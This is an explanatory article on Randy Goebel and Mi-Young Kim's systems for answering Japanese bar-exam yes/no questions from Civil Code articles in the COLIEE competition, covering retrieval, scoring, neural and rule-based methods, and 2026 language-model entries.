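# Randy Goebel and Mi-Young Kim's research on legal question answering and textual entailment

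## What does a bar-exam question ask a machine to do?

Legal question answering is a branch of natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language. Its programs answer questions about the law from legal texts such as statutes. Since 2013, Randy Goebel and Mi-Young Kim, computer scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada, have worked on a narrow form of this problem, in which a program must answer yes/no questions from the Japanese bar exam using the articles of Japan's Civil Code. They also help run the yearly contest on this task, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE).

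### The researchers and the competition

Goebel's earlier work was on the theory of reasoning. His University of Alberta profile, *Randy Goebel, PhD*, lists abduction (reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them) and belief revision (how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them). He also co-founded the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Kim's field is language processing. Her University of Alberta page lists a doctorate from Pohang University of Science and Technology (POSTECH) in South Korea and papers on splitting long sentences into clauses and working out how the clauses depend on one another. Goebel recruited her from POSTECH (Salifou 2023, *A human interest story*). Kim is first author of most of the papers on the Alberta bar-exam programs, and Ying Xu, also at Alberta, co-wrote several of the early ones.

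Goebel's colleague Ken Satoh, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, took a law degree while working as a professor because he wanted to advance the use of AI in legal reasoning. He failed the bar exam five times before passing it. Goebel told Amii (2019) that Satoh's frustration with how the exam was run led the two of them to start COLIEE, a competition based on its questions. *Call for participation*, the first call for entries, which Pfeifer (2014) forwarded to a mailing list, named Kim, Goebel and Satoh as coordinators and set two tasks: find the articles of the Civil Code that help to answer a question, and check whether given articles entail it. Entrants could work in Japanese or in English translation.

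The COLIEE (2015) call named these tasks Phase One and Phase Two and listed a Phase Three, in which a program receives only the question and must do both tasks. The COLIEE (2016) call kept this scheme. The labels have changed several times since, so the same number can refer to different tasks in papers a year apart.

| Edition | Find the articles | Answer yes/no, articles supplied | Answer yes/no from the question alone |
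|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Phase One | Phase Two | Phase Three |
| 2017 | Task 1 | not held | Task 2 |
| 2018 | Task 3 | not held | Task 4 |
| 2026 | part of Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 3 |

The task numbering jumped in 2018 because the organisers added two tasks on judgments of the Canadian Federal Court. Japan decides cases mainly under written codes, while Canadian courts also rely heavily on earlier judgments. Kano, Yoshioka and colleagues (2019) describe the new tasks in *法律文書処理の国際コンテスト型ワークショップ COLIEE2018 の開催*, a Japanese-language report on that year's contest. In Task 1, a program picks out which of 200 earlier cases a given judgment relied on. In Task 2, it finds the paragraph of an earlier case that entails the new decision. Goebel's group oversees the Canadian tasks. In *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation*, Satoh (2026) announced that Task 3, previously a plain search, would require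 entrants to submit a yes/no answer together with the articles it is based on.

Kim and Goebel both organise the contest and enter it. Their program came first in 2015, according to an overview they wrote with Satoh, and Salifou counts six straight first places for the team on the yes/no questions from 2014 to 2019. Other organisers also compete, including Yoshinobu Kano of Shizuoka University, a coordinator since 2015, who entered a system in 2017. The scoring leaves little room for favour, because it is a count of matches with a fixed answer key. But the test questions come from past exams, so anyone could look up the answers, and the contest depends on entrants obeying its rule against human intervention once they have downloaded the questions. Language models add to the problem, since the exam may have been in their training data. Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture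 LLM Ensembles*, a paper on their own entry, report that the 2026 rules for the statute tasks required models from before 15 July 2025, presumably for this reason.

### Finding the law and deciding what follows from it

Statute retrieval means finding the articles of a code that a reader needs in order to answer a question. The organisers define it through the answer. Given a question Q and the whole Civil Code, a program must return the articles S1, S2, ..., Sn for which one of two things holds:

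Entails(S1, S2, ..., Sn, Q) or Entails(S1, S2, ..., Sn, not Q)

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. The textual entailment task is to decide whether the articles entail Q, which makes the answer "yes", or the opposite of Q, which makes it "no". There is no third answer for a question that the code leaves open.

An article therefore counts as relevant if it settles the question, whether or not it discusses the same subject. If several articles settle the question together, or each would settle it alone, all of them are relevant. Law students decided which articles belong to which question. One example in the 2015 call needs two articles on a seller's warranty. It states that a time limit applies to the buyer's claim if someone else holds a right to use the land sold, but not if the buyer loses the property to a mortgage. Article 566 sets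 a one-year limit for the first situation. Article 567 deals with the mortgage and mentions no limit. The official answer is yes, and half of it rests on the absence of a time limit in Article 567.

It is not always so clear which articles are relevant to a question. In NII Today's *Understanding "Juris-Informatics"* (2022), Masaharu Yoshioka of Hokkaido University, another organiser, explained that articles refer to one another in chains. A question about a minor arguably depends on the article that sets the age of majority, but listing that article every time the word "minor" appears would be excessive.

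Programs have more trouble when the question and the article use different words. In *Overview of Japanese Statute Law Retrieval and Entailment Task at COLIEE-2018*, Yoshioka, Kano and colleagues compared eight runs (sets of submitted answers) on the 51 questions with a single relevant article. Every run ranked the right article first for 28 of these questions. But one question was about a nineteen-year-old who gives away inherited money and then revokes the gift without the consent of the person with "parental authority" over him. The relevant provision, Article 5, uses the term "statutory agent" instead, and none of the eight runs ranked it in the top ten.

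### Third-party duress and Article 96

Shared words can also mislead. *Applying a Convolutional Neural Network to Legal Question Answering*, Kim, Xu and Goebel's paper on the 2015 system, includes a question about contracts made under threat. A third party's duress has induced someone to make a "manifestation of intention" to another person. The Code uses this term for a declaration meant to have legal effect, such as accepting an offer. According to the question, the victim may rescind the declaration on the basis of duress only if the other person knew of the duress or was negligent in not knowing.

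The relevant provision is Article 96, which in the version they print has three paragraphs:

1. A person may rescind a manifestation of intention that fraud or duress induced.
2. If a third party committed the fraud, the person may rescind only if the other party knew of it.
3. Rescission because of fraud does not hold against a third party who did not know.

Kim and colleagues do not answer the question, and neither do Kano, Kim and colleagues (2017), who reprint it in *Overview of COLIEE 2017*. Judging from the article, the answer is no. Paragraph 1 covers both fraud and duress and does not specify who must have made the threat. Paragraph 2 adds a condition about the other party's knowledge, but only for fraud. A victim of third-party duress may therefore rescind under paragraph 1 whether or not the other party knew about the duress, so the "only if" in the question is false.

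This reading assumes that third-party duress is free of the knowledge condition, which the article does not state. The reader infers it because paragraph 1 names both wrongs and paragraph 2 names only one. The official answer to the warranty question depends on the same sort of inference from silence, so this step is consistent with the competition's approach.

Nearly every phrase of the question appears somewhere in the article: the manifestation of intention, the duress, the third party, the rescission, and the condition that the other party knew. A program that measured only this overlap would tend to answer yes. If "fraud" replaced "duress" and the words about negligence were removed, the question would restate paragraph 2 and the answer would be yes. The words about negligence were a second mismatch with the article as printed, but the current text in Japanese Law Translation's *Civil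 Code* is closer to the question, since paragraph 2 now applies if the other party "knew or could have known". The paragraph still covers only fraud, so the answer is still no.

The reverse happens too. Another exam statement in the competition's data says that if you shove someone out of the path of a car and ruin their expensive kimono, you need not pay for it. The answer is yes, under Article 698, which excuses a person who manages another's affairs to save them from imminent danger, unless that person acts in bad faith or with gross negligence. The article mentions neither cars nor clothing. Kano, Yoshioka and colleagues explain that a program has to recognize that being about to be hit by a car is an imminent danger, that shoving the person is a way of freeing them from it, and that the rescue is "management of business" in the Code's sense. They remark that ordinary intuition helps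 little with the last step.

### How the competition scores an answer

The early competitions scored retrieval with precision, recall and F-measure. Suppose three questions have five relevant articles between them, and a program returns four articles, three of them relevant. Precision is the share of the returned articles that are relevant, 3/4 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the relevant articles that the program found, 3/5 or 0.60. The F-measure combines the two:

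F = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The F-measure is low if either precision or recall is low. A program that returned all 724 articles in the 2015 data for a question with one relevant article would have perfect recall but an F-measure below 0.003.

The Alberta entry in 2015 returned 79 articles for 79 questions, and 50 of the articles were correct. Its precision was 0.633, its recall 0.490 and its F-measure 0.553. This recall implies about 102 relevant articles, so a program that returned one article per question could have reached a recall of at most about 0.77, even if every article were correct.

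In 2018 the organisers switched to the F2 measure, which gives recall more weight:

F2 = (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall)

For the program that returned four articles, this comes to about 0.63, closer to its recall. Yoshioka and colleagues reasoned that retrieval is a preparatory step for entailment, and that an entailment program can pick the useful article out of a slightly long list, though it cannot use one that is missing. They also began to score each question separately and average the results, so that a question with three relevant articles no longer counted for more than one with a single relevant article.

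The measure for yes/no answers is accuracy, the share of questions a program gets right, so six out of ten is 0.60. An accuracy score needs to be compared with a baseline. In the 2014 data that Kim and colleagues used for development, the answer was yes for 100 of the 179 questions, so a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 55.87%. Such a program would score near 50% on any set with a roughly even mix of true and false statements. The more common answer varies from year to year, and in 2018 it was no, by 35 questions to 34.

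The tests are also small. The 2015 entailment test had 66 questions, so each counted for about 1.5 percentage points. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 40 or more right (61%) about one time in twenty. Kano, Yoshioka and colleagues say that a few dozen questions are too few for a stable evaluation. They note that the 2018 winning system, which scored 64%, had scored above 70% the year before. A gap of two or three points between entrants in a single year is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

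Accuracy also doesn't show whether a program that must find the articles itself found the right ones, because a "yes" earns the same credit either way. Yoshioka told NII Today that if the retrieval goes wrong, the answer is meaningless even when it happens to be correct. The organisers first imagined one continuous system from question to answer, but because retrieval was poor, they tested entailment separately, as if an ideal search had already found the right articles.

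### What the task leaves out

The Japanese bar exam has a multiple-choice part and an essay part, and its main subjects are constitutional, civil and criminal law. COLIEE uses the civil-law multiple-choice questions and splits each into separate true/false statements. Cao, Nishino and colleagues, including Satoh, extended the true/false format to the Penal Code and the Constitution in the *JBE-QA* dataset (2025). *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) argues against splitting the questions because a real question can require a candidate to weigh several propositions together, under scoring rules that separate statements do not reproduce.

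Amii wrote in 2019 that Goebel had led a team whose program "passed the exams in 2017". Salifou's claim that the program could pass the yes/no portion is closer to the evidence. In 2017 the best Alberta run answered 56 of 78 civil-law statements correctly, and it wrote no essays. The organisers had warned in the 2015 call that their measures served only to rank entries, and they forbade entrants to use the rankings in advertising.

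*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) uses 161 questions from the essay part of the exam, from 2017 to 2023. Unlike a COLIEE statement, which comes with the legal issues already identified, each essay question describes a detailed situation, and the candidate has to identify the issues, choose between competing interpretations of statutes and precedents, and build an argument.

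The facts in a bar-exam question are also settled. In the kimono question, nobody disputes that the car was coming or that the shove was necessary. A court would have to establish both from evidence before applying Article 698, and the two sides might well give different accounts.

A yes/no answer also comes without reasons. Kano told NII Today in 2022 that a machine can always get about half of such questions right, and that the organisers were looking for tasks from which they could learn more about how a program reaches its judgment. The 2026 competition includes two pilot tasks on Japanese tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm. In one, programs must give the outcome of a claim from the facts and arguments, and in the other, the rationale behind the arguments that were accepted. The bar-exam tasks still require no reasons other than the articles themselves in Task 3.

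## How did the 2014 and 2015 systems find the law and answer yes or no?

Kim, Xu and Goebel built their first bar-exam program with Satoh in 2013, a year before the competition began. Legal experts had picked out the articles for each question, so the program only had to do the textual entailment half of the task. *Answering Yes/No Questions in Legal Bar Exams* (2014) describes how it used commas and fixed text patterns to split the question and the article into premises and conclusions, then sorted the questions into easy and difficult ones. For the easy ones, it checked for negations and antonyms against a list made for legal language. For the difficult ones, it used unsupervised learning, which looks for groups in data without access to the right answers. In *Lexical-Morphological Modeling for Legal Text Analysis*, Carvalho, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), who themselves entered the competition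 for the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), give the program's accuracy as 68.36% on easy questions and 60.02% on difficult ones.

The 2014 system had to find the articles as well as answer yes or no. It appears as "Alberta-KXG" in the programme of JURISIN (2014), the workshop that hosted the competition. The 2015 system kept the 2014 search method but replaced the answering method with a neural network.

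### Ranking the articles

The search began with TF-IDF, a relevance score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The program first reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "attends" and "attended" counted as the same term. Kim and colleagues give the score of an article A for a question Q as

tf-idf(Q, A) = Σ tf(t, A) × (1 + log idf(t))²

The sum runs over the terms t in the question. tf(t, A) is the number of times t occurs in the article, and idf(t) is meant to measure how rare t is in the Code. The paper defines idf(t) as the number of articles that contain t, but this would give common words the most weight. The formula works as intended if idf(t) is the total number of articles divided by the number that contain t.

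Suppose "duress" occurs in 4 of the 724 articles and "party" in 200. With natural logarithms, each "duress" in an article adds (1 + log 181)² ≈ 38.4 to its score, and each "party" adds (1 + log 3.62)² ≈ 5.2. An article would need eight uses of "party" to outweigh one "duress". The search software, Lucene, also adjusts scores for article length, because long articles would otherwise score higher just because they contain more words.

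TF-IDF sets these weights by a formula, whereas a ranking SVM learns them from examples. It is a support vector machine trained on pairs of documents to put the more relevant one first. If Ai is a relevant article for question Q and Aj is a less relevant one, the weights w should satisfy

w · Φ(Q, Ai) > w · Φ(Q, Aj)

Φ(Q, A) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe how the question and the article match. The dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The Alberta system used three types of feature:

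- **Words:** 1 if a given word occurs in both the question and the article, otherwise 0.
- **Dependency pairs:** 1 if both texts contain the same two words in a direct grammatical link, such as a verb and its object, otherwise 0.
- **TF-IDF:** the score described above.

The numbers below are invented. Article B has the higher TF-IDF score, perhaps because it repeats "party" many times, but the ranking SVM puts Article A first.

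| Feature | Weight | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "duress" in both texts | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| "party" in both texts | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| "rescind" + "manifestation" linked in both | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| TF-IDF score, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 1.80 | 0.55 |

The ranking SVM only reordered the articles that TF-IDF had retrieved, so it could not recover one that shared too few words with the question. Carvalho and colleagues give an extreme example from their system, which also matched words. For a question about someone who mends a neighbour's fence to keep burglars out of their own house, the system ranked the relevant article, on managing another person's business, 424th.

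The Alberta team's two papers differ widely on how much the ranking SVM helped. *Legal Question Answering Using Ranking SVM and Syntactic/Semantic Similarity* (2015) describes the 2014 system. In its abstract, Kim, Xu and Goebel report that the SVM nearly doubled mean average precision, a measure of how close to the top of the list the relevant articles come. They compared it with TF-IDF and with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method that matches texts by topic. In the paper on the 2015 system, the improvement over TF-IDF is only from 0.294 to 0.302, on 267 questions. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference. They describe the features as the same, but the abstract on the 2014 system mentions words and the scores from TF-IDF and LDA, while the feature list for the 2015 system has dependency pairs and no LDA score.

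The 2015 figures are also better than they look, because even a perfect ranking would have scored only about 0.5. The paper defines its measure as the average of the precision at each of the top five ranks. If a question has one relevant article and the program ranks it first, the five precisions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which average 0.46. The maximum was slightly higher than this because the questions had 1.22 relevant articles on average.

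The ranking SVM had the best F-measure in the 2015 competition, 0.553, ahead of JAIST with 0.508 and a third entry with 0.415. Kim and colleagues do not report what TF-IDF alone would have scored on the test, but it might also have won, given how close it was to the ranking SVM in development.

### Rules and clusters

For the yes/no step, the team worked in Korean, translating the Japanese text with Excite, an online translation tool. They chose Korean because its grammar is similar to that of Japanese and one of them, a native speaker, could check the translations for errors. They could also use a Korean parser that Kim and two colleagues had published in 2001. The team considered the translations good enough for stable performance, but they give no measurements.

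The 2014 system split each question and article into a condition and a conclusion and compared their negations. Kim and Goebel (2017), in *Two-step Cascaded Textual Entailment for Legal Bar Exam Question Answering*, explain these steps more fully for a later system that reused them. Their program cuts sentences at commas and at words such as "if", "unless" and "when". It treats the last segment as the conclusion, which suits Korean and Japanese because the main clause normally comes last. Its dictionary of negative expressions includes "not" and "without" as well as words like "rescind", "revoke" and "lack". A clause has negation level 1 if it contains an odd number of negations and 0 if the number is even, so "may not revoke" has level 0. For an easy question, the program answers yes if the two conditions have the same level and the two conclusions do too, and no otherwise.

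For example, Article 177 of the Civil Code provides that changes in rights to land may not be asserted against third parties unless they are registered. The "unless" gives the condition level 1, and the "not" gives the conclusion level 1. If an exam statement were that such changes may be asserted even if they are not registered, its condition would have level 1 and its conclusion level 0, so the program would correctly answer no. But the program would also answer no to the statement that the changes may be asserted if they are registered, because both parts have level 0, even though most readers would accept that statement. On the third-party duress question, the levels match, so the rule gives yes, although the correct answer is no.

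The program used k-means clustering to sort difficult questions into two groups, based on features such as whether the main verbs in the question and its article had the same meaning and whether their negation levels matched. K-means starts with two centres, assigns each question to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

The groups come without labels, so Kim and Goebel used the rule's answers to the easy questions to label each group yes or no. Suppose the rule had answered yes to 28 of the 40 easy questions (70%) in one group and 18 of the 45 (40%) in the other. The program would then answer yes to every difficult question in the first group and no to every difficult question in the second.

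This procedure does not use the official answers. Kim and Goebel chose it because they had too few questions to set some aside for training. Its weakness is that the two groups may differ in how closely the wording matches rather than in whether the article supports the statement. Any mistakes in the easy answers also carry over into the labels. Even so, rules and clustering together did slightly better than an SVM trained on the official answers, with 61.96% against 59.43% on the 179 questions from 2014.

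### The 2015 network

In 2015 the team replaced the rules and clusters with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filter along its input and pools the results. The similarly titled *Legal Question Answering using Ranking SVM and Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) is by Do, Nguyen and colleagues at JAIST and describes a different system.

The program first picked the article sentence most relevant to the question. It then removed very common words, such as "the", from both sentences and represented each remaining word with a word embedding, a list of 50 numbers learned from the words it appears with. Words with similar uses get similar embeddings. The program averaged the embeddings in each sentence, which left 50 numbers per sentence. An average ignores word order, so "the buyer sued the seller" and "the seller sued the buyer" have the same average.

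The team took this method from *Deep Learning for Answer Sentence Selection* (Yu, Hermann and colleagues, 2014), which describes a program that picked out sentences containing the answer to a factual question. Yu and colleagues used ready-made embeddings and recommended training them on a large corpus. Kim and colleagues trained theirs on the COLIEE 2014 data, which is very little text for the purpose.

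The network received 304 numbers for each question:

| Inputs | What they represent |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | Averaged embeddings of the question and the article sentence |
| 101–200 | Embeddings of the root words of their conditions |
| 201–300 | Embeddings of the root words of their conclusions |
| 301–304 | Negation levels of the two conditions and two conclusions |

The root word is the word that the rest of a clause depends on grammatically, usually the main verb. The first 300 inputs alternate between numbers from the question and numbers from the article, so the first number for the question is next to the first number for the article.

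The filter takes two neighbouring inputs, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds a constant b:

cᵢ = max(0, t₁vᵢ + t₂vᵢ₊₁ + b)

The rectifier is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With weights of 1 and −1 and b = 0, a question value of 0.7 and an article value of 0.2 give 0.5. Swapping the two values gives −0.5, which the rectifier turns into 0.

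The pooling step adds up the filter's outputs in threes to produce 101 sums. That requires 303 outputs, so the filter must have moved along one input at a time. About half of its outputs therefore combine different kinds of feature, such as the first number for the article and the second number for the question. Kim and colleagues had chosen a filter of width two because neighbouring inputs represented the same kind of feature, but that is true of only about half of the neighbouring pairs.

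The best version had a hidden layer of 100 nodes between the pooled sums and the answer. It also used dropout, which randomly left out 10% of the inputs and 60% of the hidden nodes for each training example. This makes it harder for the network to fit accidental patterns in a small training set.

Kim and colleagues write the probability that the answer is yes as

p(y = 1 | q, a) = rectifier(qᵀMa + b)

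q and a are the vectors for the question and the article sentence. M is a learned matrix that turns the article vector into a predicted question, and multiplying by q measures how well the prediction matches the real question. A rectifier's output has no upper limit, so the result could be 3 or 30, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The original formula, by Yu and colleagues, used a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A program could still use a cut-off to turn the rectifier's output into yes or no, but the output would not be interpretable as a degree of confidence.

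### Accuracy and chance

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on the 179 questions from 2014:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 55.87% |
| CNN with linguistic features only, no dropout | 56.30% |
| SVM with the 2015 features | 60.12% |
| Rules and k-means clustering (2014) | 61.96% |
| CNN with embeddings, no dropout | 62.65% |
| CNN with embeddings and dropout | 63.87% |

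They concluded that the CNN outperformed the older methods. It beat the 2014 method by 1.91 percentage points, or about three questions. If the two methods had disagreed on 31 questions, for example, the CNN would have been right on 17 and the older method on 14. Even if both methods were equally likely to be right on those questions, the CNN would do at least that well by chance more than a third of the time. The CNN's 63.87% is also the score of the best setting the team found. If they chose that setting using these same questions, as seems likely, the score is somewhat too high.

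The embeddings made a larger difference. Without them, the network answered about 11 fewer questions correctly and did little better than always answering yes. The 2014 system had done much better with negation, syntax and word meanings, so the network seems to have used the linguistic features poorly.

In the 2015 competition, the CNN answered 66.67% of 66 questions correctly when it received the right articles. On the combined task, in which the program had to find the articles itself, it scored 65.82% on 79 questions. Both results came first. An approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p on n questions is

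p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 44 correct answers out of 66, the confidence interval is 0.667 ± 0.114, or roughly 55% to 78%. The program was probably better than a coin toss, but the test cannot show whether it was slightly or much better. For the combined task, with 52 correct answers out of 79, the interval is about 55% to 76%. The next two entries on that task scored 62.0% (49 correct) and 58.2% (46 correct), so the Alberta system won by three questions.

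The combined score is surprisingly high given how the search performed. Only 50 of the 79 articles the search returned were correct, so if it returned one per question, the system answered 29 questions from an irrelevant article. Guessing would have got 14 or 15 of these right, and the system would then have needed about 75% on the other 50 to reach its total of 52. That is better than it did when it always had the right articles. The two tests used different years' exams and the numbers are small, so the difference may be chance. Alternatively, the network's answers may have depended less on the article than they should have.

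Scores in development did not reliably predict test scores either. Carvalho and colleagues' entailment program reached 61% on the training questions but only 37.88% (25 correct answers) on the same 66 test questions. They blamed overfitting, meaning that the program had learned accidental features of the training data. They also ran out of time to make the program handle negation.

### Where the network failed

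Kim and colleagues could not trace any errors to the network's design or the embeddings, so they classified the wrong answers by type of question. Paraphrase, where the question and the article express the same thing in different words, accounted for 38.85% of the errors, and complex conditions for 28.09%. Questions about exceptions to a rule made up 9.14%, and questions describing a specific example of a general rule, as the kimono question does, made up 6.28%. Smaller shares came from references to other articles and from mistakes in separating conditions from conclusions. The list has no category for mistranslation into Korean, so any such errors must fall under the others. For future work, the team proposed a dictionary of paraphrases.

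### The claim to be first

Kim and colleagues' study was not the first to adapt deep learning for textual entailment, although they wrote that, to their knowledge, it was. In August 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reported results from a neural network trained on a new collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. In September, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) reported in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* that this network was 77.6% accurate and that their own, which processes the second sentence in light of the first, reached 83.5%.

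The Alberta team may not have known of either paper when they wrote theirs. According to the JURISIN (2015) call, test runs were due by 21 August and papers by 4 September. But Bowman and colleagues also mention earlier neural networks for entailment, which had not been competitive with other methods, and the Alberta team's claim still appeared in the version published in 2017. The team may well have been the first to use deep learning for entailment between statutes and exam questions.

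Bowman and colleagues built their collection because they considered the existing ones, which often had fewer than a thousand examples, too small for training neural networks. Their collection had 550,152 training pairs, about 2,000 times as many as the 267 training questions that COLIEE released in 2015. The sentences were also much simpler. In one pair, a photo caption describes a soccer game with several male players, and the statement that some men are playing a sport follows from it. The first sentence of a pair had 14 words on average, compared with 36 in the second paragraph of Article 96.

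## What did logic, and later language models, add?

For the 2017 competition, Kim and Goebel set the neural network aside and returned to their 2014 approach, which answered easy questions with rules and sorted the difficult ones by clustering. They now had 581 past questions to work with. They mainly added a logical representation of each article that separated exceptions from the general rule.

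### Rules with exceptions

Kim and Goebel's example is an article on adult wards, people a court has placed under guardianship because they cannot manage their own affairs. Under the article, an adult ward's juristic act (one meant to have legal effect, such as a contract) "may be rescinded". A proviso exempts acts of daily life, such as buying household items.

The program cut the article into parts, using the words "Provided, however" to find the exception. The proviso does not spell out its own legal result, so the program made one by negating the main conclusion:

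| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | An adult ward performs a juristic act |
| Conclusion | The act may be rescinded |
| Exception condition | The act relates to daily life, such as buying household items |
| Exception conclusion | NOT (the act may be rescinded) |

It then replaced the words with class numbers from the Kadokawa thesaurus, which sorts words into about 1,100 classes of meaning. "Rescind", for example, is in class 444 (cancel). Two words in the same class counted as a match, so the program could recognise some paraphrases, which had been the 2015 network's largest source of error. The team again translated the Japanese text into Korean, and used a Korean parser to work out who did what to what.

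A question counted as easy if the article contained the classes of all its verbs and of their subjects and objects. In the training data, 47.85% of the questions were easy. Other researchers had translated sentences into formal logic and used a theorem prover to check whether one followed from another. Kim and Goebel describe their method as a simplification of this. They found it difficult to compare the meanings of two logical representations, so for easy questions the program only counted negations.

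### Can an adult ward cancel a grocery purchase?

Suppose an exam statement is that if an adult ward buys groceries, the purchase may be rescinded. The program's dictionary counts "rescind" as a negation, so the conclusions have these negation levels:

| Conclusion | Negations | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Article, general rule: "may be rescinded" | 1 | 1 |
| Article, exception: NOT "may be rescinded" | 2 | 0 |
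| Exam statement: "may be rescinded" | 1 | 1 |

The statement is about a daily purchase, so the program compares it with the exception. Neither condition contains a negation, so their levels match. The conclusions have levels 1 and 0, which don't match, so the program correctly answers no. If it had compared the statement with the general rule, all the levels would have matched and it would have wrongly answered yes. The 2014 system had no separate category for exceptions.

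The example works only if the thesaurus puts groceries in the same class as household items. Otherwise the question does not count as easy, and the program answers it by clustering. Kim and Goebel acknowledge that the representation also ignores the difference between "may" and "must". The program would therefore accept a statement that a ward's juristic acts must be rescinded.

The program used k-means clustering for the difficult questions, as in 2014. Four of its six features recorded shared thesaurus classes, and the other two recorded matching negation levels.

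### What the 2017 score measured

The system answered 56 of the 78 test questions correctly (71.79%) and came first. The two runners-up each answered 51 correctly (65.38%). The 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy, calculated as for the 2015 results, is about 62% to 82%, which includes the score of both runners-up.

Kim and Goebel also tested the system with one step removed:

| Version | Correct answers | Accuracy |
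|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56 | 71.79% |
| Without the logical representation | 48 | 61.54% |
| Without clustering | 35 | 44.87% |

Without clustering, the program decided every question by its negation level alone and did worse than random guessing would on average. If both versions treated the easy questions alike, the full system's 21 extra correct answers all came from difficult questions. The test had about 41 difficult questions if it resembled the training data, so negation counting alone would have got at most about 20 of them right. The logical representation added eight correct answers, but part of that gain could be luck because the test was so small.

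The search for articles was weaker than the answers. The team used TF-IDF without the ranking SVM and ranked sixth of 16 runs, with an F-measure of 0.553. The run with the best search, at 0.632, answered only 44 questions correctly. Of the 78 articles the Alberta program returned, 52 were relevant. By the same reasoning as for 2015, the program would have needed about 83% accuracy on the questions with a relevant article to reach its total of correct answers, so its answers were again more accurate than its search results would suggest.

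This result is presumably the basis for Amii's statement that the program had passed the bar exam in 2017. But Cao and colleagues explain that on a typical multiple-choice question, a candidate must label every statement in a set correctly. A program that labels about 72% of single statements correctly would get three right only about 37% of the time, if its errors were independent. The program also covered only civil law, whereas 42% of the statements in the ten years of exams that Cao and colleagues collected were about criminal or constitutional law.

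### From small networks to language models

The Alberta team returned to neural networks later in 2017. In *Textual Entailment in Legal Bar Exam Question Answering Using Deep Siamese Networks*, Kim, Lu and Goebel (2018) describe a Siamese network, in which two copies of a network with the same weights process the question and the article separately, and the program then compares their outputs. The inputs again focused on word properties and negation, and the Siamese network outperformed the team's earlier single CNN.

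The 2015 network learned its word embeddings from the competition's own small dataset. The team later adopted transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. A transformer first learns from a very large body of general text, and developers can then adapt it to a task with far fewer examples. Kim's University of Alberta page lists a 2022 paper that combined transformers with a semantic thesaurus and BM25, a relevance score similar to TF-IDF that gives less and less credit for each further repetition of a word. The title of a 2024 paper mentions only transformers. The papers on the 2025 and 2026 competition entries, with Euijin Baek as first author, describe hybrid methods, and the 2026 title specifies large language models.

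The team no longer leads the yes/no task. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Vietnam National University in Hanoi, gives the 2026 rankings for Task 4, in which the organisers supply the articles. "UA", presumably the University of Alberta, ranked fifth among the teams. It answered 75 of 82 questions correctly (91.5%), four fewer than the winner. Its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher than the 2017 program's, although that program had to find the articles itself.

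### The 2026 winners

Alshehri and colleagues, at Durham University, won Task 4 with 79 correct answers out of 82 (96.3%). Their system combined answers from several language models by voting. The basic version used nine combinations of model and prompt, with models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. The prompts differed in how they asked the model to reason. One used IRAC, a scheme from legal training in which the writer states the issue, the rule, its application to the facts and the conclusion. The winning version took the majority answer from three such groups of combinations.

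Voting made a large difference. On 258 questions from earlier competitions, the best single combination scored 84.9%, the nine-way vote 91.9% and the winning version 93.0%. Alshehri and colleagues chose the nine voters by searching for the best set on these same questions, so the last two figures are probably somewhat too high. But the nine-way vote then scored 93.9% on the new test, so the gain was real. They attribute it to models from different families making different mistakes. Pairs from different families disagreed on 17.5% of the questions, compared with 11.4% for pairs from the same family. The prompts also stated that about half the answers were yes, which is useful in an exam but is not something a person with a real legal question would know.

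Training models on the competition's own data did not help. Alshehri and colleagues fine-tuned models in five ways, using up to 10,525 examples, but the best of these reached 77.3%, below their best untuned model. This fits a problem the Alberta team had from the start, which is that past exams provide too little training material.

In Task 3, a program must find the articles and answer the question. Ngo and colleagues won with 78 correct answers out of 82 (95.1%), one fewer than the winner of Task 4, where the articles are supplied. Their program used a language model to turn each question and article into an embedding and retrieved the 20 articles closest to the question. It then reordered those articles and used the language model Qwen3-235B, given some solved examples, to answer the question.

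Ngo and colleagues credit the reordering, because their two runs without it got only 73 answers right. But those runs also used a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the difference could come from the reordering, the model or both. Results from the Durham team suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. After the competition, Alshehri and colleagues gave the articles from their own Task 3 entry to Qwen3-235B with the IRAC prompt, and the number of correct answers rose from 65 to 75.

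The winning Task 3 program had the most correct answers but was much less precise about which articles they depended on. Task 3 now required supporting articles, and the program included every relevant one, but its F2 score was only 0.22. A program that returned 20 articles for a question with one relevant article would score 0.21, so the winner seems to have submitted nearly everything it retrieved, leaving readers to work out which one or two of the 20 mattered. JNLP, which came second with 74 correct answers, also found all the relevant articles but had an F2 of 0.78.

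### Easy and hard questions again

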